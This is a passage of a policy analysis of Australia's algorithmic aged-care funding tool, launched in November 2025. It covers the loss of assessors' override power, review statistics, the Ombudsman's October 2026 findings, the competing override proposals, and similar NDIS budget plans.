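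The software still has an override function. Assessors may use it to recommend certain short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care, or residential care for someone who will not receive ongoing home support. So an assessor who thinks the algorithm has offered too little help at home can override it to recommend a nursing home but not a bigger home-care budget. The Inspector-General of Aged Care has heard of people who felt they had to enter residential care because their budgets fell so far short of their needs.

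Anyone who uses the override function must type in a reason. The department said it would monitor overrides and raise improper ones with the assessor's employer as part of managing its contract, although it promised to be "supportive and educational" at first. The contracts are worth A$1.5 billion over five years, according to *Aged care single assessment system*, an outline by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO). Employers therefore have good reason to discourage staff from making overrides that the department might consider improper.

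### The case for a binding result

The department's main argument is fairness, meaning that people with similar needs should get the same funding wherever they live and whoever assesses them. An assessor sees one person at a time, often with a worried family present, and doesn't meet the others waiting. If assessors could raise budgets freely, sympathy and persistence might count for more than need.

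On 31 March 2026, 100,191 people were waiting for an ongoing place. If assessors raised the budgets of 100 people by A$10,000 a year each, they would use A$1 million that could otherwise pay for a year of home care for about 33 other people, at the Inspector-General's average of A$30,000 each.

She uses the same average to argue the opposite. Residential care costs taxpayers about A$123,000 per person per year, so each person who can stay at home saves A$93,000 a year. On these figures, the extra A$1 million would pay for itself if it kept 11 of the 100 people out of residential care for a year. The number needed would really be higher, because people close to entering residential care need more help at home than average. Nobody has established which effect is larger. The Inspector-General wants the government to commission independent modelling of whether its funding arrangements keep people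 at home.

The department also points out that it built the algorithm on more than 22,000 assessments from the 2023 trial and later adjusted it using more than 200,000 from 2024–25. Taylor Fry's review shows that the amount of data proves little. Assessors in the trial used the incontinence and depression tests on fewer than 3% of people, probably because few people needed them. They also rarely used the cognition tests during the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. That gap is worrying, given the complaint that the algorithm underestimates dementia.

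Taylor Fry judged only whether the data were good enough to build a classification system that would run alongside human decisions. The consultants wrote that it was outside their scope to examine whether the system would perform well enough "to remove the role of a human decision-maker". The department cites 22,000 trial assessments, while Liao reports that senators heard the algorithm was never trialled before its launch. Both accounts can be true, because the trial collected answers to build an algorithm, which is different from testing how the finished algorithm would treat people if nobody could overrule it.

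### The case for letting assessors overrule it

Assessors and their supporters argue that a questionnaire will always miss something, and that the person who did the interview is best placed to notice. The Inspector-General adds that Australia routinely trusts clinicians to decide who needs help in other public programmes, such as chronic disease management under Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, wants assessors to be able to override results that are "clearly wrong". It cites the Australian and New Zealand Society for Geriatric Medicine, which considers the algorithm not clinically robust.

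Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues that each of the 11 clinical tests sometimes gives a wrong answer and that these errors compound when the algorithm combines them. If every test were right 95% of the time and their errors were unrelated, all 11 would be right for only 57% of people. This overstates the problem because assessors use only the tests a person seems to need, one wrong answer may not change the funding level, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The article's stronger objection is that no studies have examined how well the assessments predict the services people later use or what happens to them.

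Critics also accuse the department of blaming assessors' answers when the algorithm gives a poor result. The briefing notes partly support this. When staff ask how anyone will know the algorithm is right, the suggested answer is that assessors play a "critical role" by using their clinical judgment to complete the questionnaire. If a budget looks absurd, it is then natural to conclude that the assessor filled in the form badly. She risks becoming the algorithm's moral crumple zone, blamed for a result she could not override.

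Because assessors cannot change the algorithm's result, they are also tempted to adjust what they enter to get the result they want, as some American child protection workers did with their risk checklist. If Australian assessors do the same, some older people will get suitable budgets, but the department will receive misleading data about how well its algorithm works. That will make it harder for the department to keep its promise to monitor results and improve the algorithm.

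### How many people have asked for a review

An older person, or a supporter registered to act for them, has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider a funding level. Liao reports 989 requests for review in the about seven months since November 2025, compared with 170 in the 2024–25 financial year. The monthly rate rose roughly tenfold.

By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 of the 989:

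| Outcome | Requests | Share of finalised requests |
|---|---|---|
| Department changed or set aside the decision | 132 | 22% |
| Department confirmed the decision | 92 | 15% |
| Person withdrew the request | 215 | 35% |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Outcome not given | 65 | 11% |

The department changed 59% of the decisions that it either changed or confirmed. People seldom ask for a review unless they think something has gone wrong, so this high rate cannot show how often the algorithm makes mistakes in general. It is also unclear why so many people withdrew. Some may have had the problem fixed informally, while others may have given up, moved into residential care or died.

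Fewer than one in 100 people assessed asked for a review, assuming assessors worked at about their 2024–25 pace of more than 200,000 assessments a year. Most of the others may have been satisfied, but many applicants are frail and some have dementia, and the Inspector-General warns that relying on complaints puts too much of the burden on such people.

The published totals do not show whether the department changed the 132 decisions because an answer was wrong or missing, or because the budget was too small even though the answers were accurate. If its reviewers must apply the same rules as the delegates, only the first kind of challenge can succeed.

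### What the Ombudsman found

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the national government, announced an inquiry in April 2026. Human rights officials welcomed it in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) and stressed the need for human oversight, transparency and a right of review. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported criticism that the inquiry was too narrow because it would examine complaints about the algorithm but not the algorithm itself. MND Australia also asked the Ombudsman to go further.

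The report, released on 26 October, found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Public information did not adequately explain how a person's answers led to a result. The department had also not complied with the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations on publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions and on having a body audit them.

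The Ombudsman said the tool would remain a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. A year earlier, one of the department's own officials had written in an email that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the official meant that the algorithm was simple enough for an expert to follow. But the official acknowledged in the same email that the rules spelled out only the first two layers and left out the equations for the third, the compounding factors, so a family could not have worked out the result from the law alone.

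That email discussed the recommendation on published algorithms that the Ombudsman later said the department had not met. Officials therefore knew about the recommendation 13 days before the launch. The department eventually published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the Ombudsman's report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but was not yet sure that outside experts could use the information to reproduce a person's result.

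The critics who thought the inquiry too narrow were partly right. It examined how the department ran and explained the system, and it noted that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool under earlier legislation. But it did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. Its finding of unreasonable administration would stand even if nearly every budget were right.

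The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The second ground resembles the standard that guardians apply, and would again require someone to consider the individual. The department "noted" the recommendation without committing to act on it.

### The override bill and the government's alternative

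An opposition senator, Anne Ruston, had already introduced a bill to restore the override. It would let qualified assessors vary the algorithm's result if they thought it was wrong in their clinical judgment, and require decision letters to explain how the tool had been used. Anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who believed the algorithm's result was wrong would have a right to reassessment. The Senate passed the bill on 2 July 2026 with support from several parties, but it had not become law when the Ombudsman reported in October.

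On the day of the Senate vote, the aged care minister, Sam Rae, announced a different plan, under which assessment organisations could refer a case to the head of the department if the tool had failed to capture someone's needs. The government now expects these referrals to start in January 2027 and to cover exceptional circumstances. The Inspector-General of Aged Care wanted assessors to have the power to overrule the algorithm by the end of 2026. She thinks the referral plan falls well short of an override, and she doubts that the government even accepts that assessors should have this power.

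The two proposals would affect accountability differently. Under Ruston's bill, the assessor who met the applicant could correct the result straight away and would have to defend the correction. This might bring back some of the inconsistency the department wanted to remove, although the department could limit it by comparing how often different assessors overrode the tool. Under the minister's plan, the department would keep control of spending and would see the difficult cases together, which could help it spot a fault in the rules. But an assessor would first have to persuade her organisation to refer the case, and the applicant would have to wait for the department's answer.

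Applicants already waited a median of 347 days between applying and starting ongoing Support at Home services, according to an April 2026 department report that the Inspector-General cites. For someone who is deteriorating quickly, a correct decision after another few months may come too late to help.

The government has also announced an independent review of the funding and priority algorithms, and expects to publish the report in the first half of 2027. If the reviewers test whether the algorithms' results are clinically right, they will fill the largest gap in the Ombudsman's work.

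### Computer-generated disability budgets

Australia is planning something similar for younger people. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. While the Ombudsman was looking into aged care, the scheme was moving towards using computer tools to generate budgets after assessing each person's needs, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. Parliament had passed a law in 2024 allowing the scheme to calculate budgets from needs assessments, but it left the method to later rules.

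The plan could restrict appeals more than the aged-care system does. Under proposals that became public in December 2025, a tribunal that disagreed with someone's budget could order a new assessment but could not set a different budget. A new assessment would help if the assessor had misunderstood the person, but not if the formula gave too little weight to the person's condition. The scheme could still apply lessons from the aged-care dispute by publishing its formula and testing it against experts' judgments before making it binding.

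### The five questions before and after the change

The earlier arrangement was hardly a model of accountability, since an assessor's real reasons might never have reached the file. Even so, the answers to the five questions changed considerably:

| Question | Before November 2025 | Since November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | A delegate, advised by an assessor | The delegate in law, but in practice the people who wrote the rules and equations |
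| Who must explain? | The delegate and assessor, who could give their own reasons | The delegate for the individual result, the department and minister for the rules |
| Can a forum check the reasons? | Yes, by questioning the people involved and reading their notes | Partly, since experts may not be able to reproduce a result |
| Who can change the result? | The delegate, or the department on review | The department on review, or the government by amending the rules |
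| Who bears the consequences? | The older person | The older person, with some political cost to the minister |

In February 2026 the independent MP Monique Ryan asked Rae in parliament whether his reforms were "just 'robo aged care'" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). Senators have since questioned his officials, and two watchdogs have criticised the department. Rae's answers have not been very informative. Liao reports that when an interviewer pressed him on whether a human could override the result, he replied, "An algorithm is just a process".

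The comparison with Robodebt in Ryan's question is only partly apt. Robodebt was unlawful, so a recipient who reached a court or tribunal could expect to win. The aged-care algorithm applies rules that the government made under an Act of Parliament, so an applicant cannot win just by showing that the delegate followed the formula. She would have to show an error in her answers or a flaw in the rules, or the law would have to change.

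None of this shows whether older people now receive better or worse budgets, because the whole country switched on the same day, leaving no control group. When the override was removed, a new Act also came into force, eight funding levels replaced four, and many people began paying more towards their care. Any of these changes, or the press coverage, could have led to more requests for review. The same problem would affect a comparison of hospital admissions or moves into residential care before and after November 2025.

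The department may already have some of the missing evidence. If it ran the algorithm alongside human decisions in 2024–25, as it had planned, and kept both results, it could publish how often they differed and in which direction. That would test Open Forum's suggestion that the algorithm may systematically award less than experts would, though it would not show which result was right when the two differed.

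The independent reviewers could ask two experienced assessors to interview the same 1,000 applicants separately and choose a funding level for each without seeing the algorithm's result. If the assessors agreed with each other in 900 cases but with the algorithm in only 700, the algorithm would probably be missing something that assessors notice. If they agreed with each other in only 700 cases, the department would have a much stronger argument that restoring the override would mainly bring back inconsistency.
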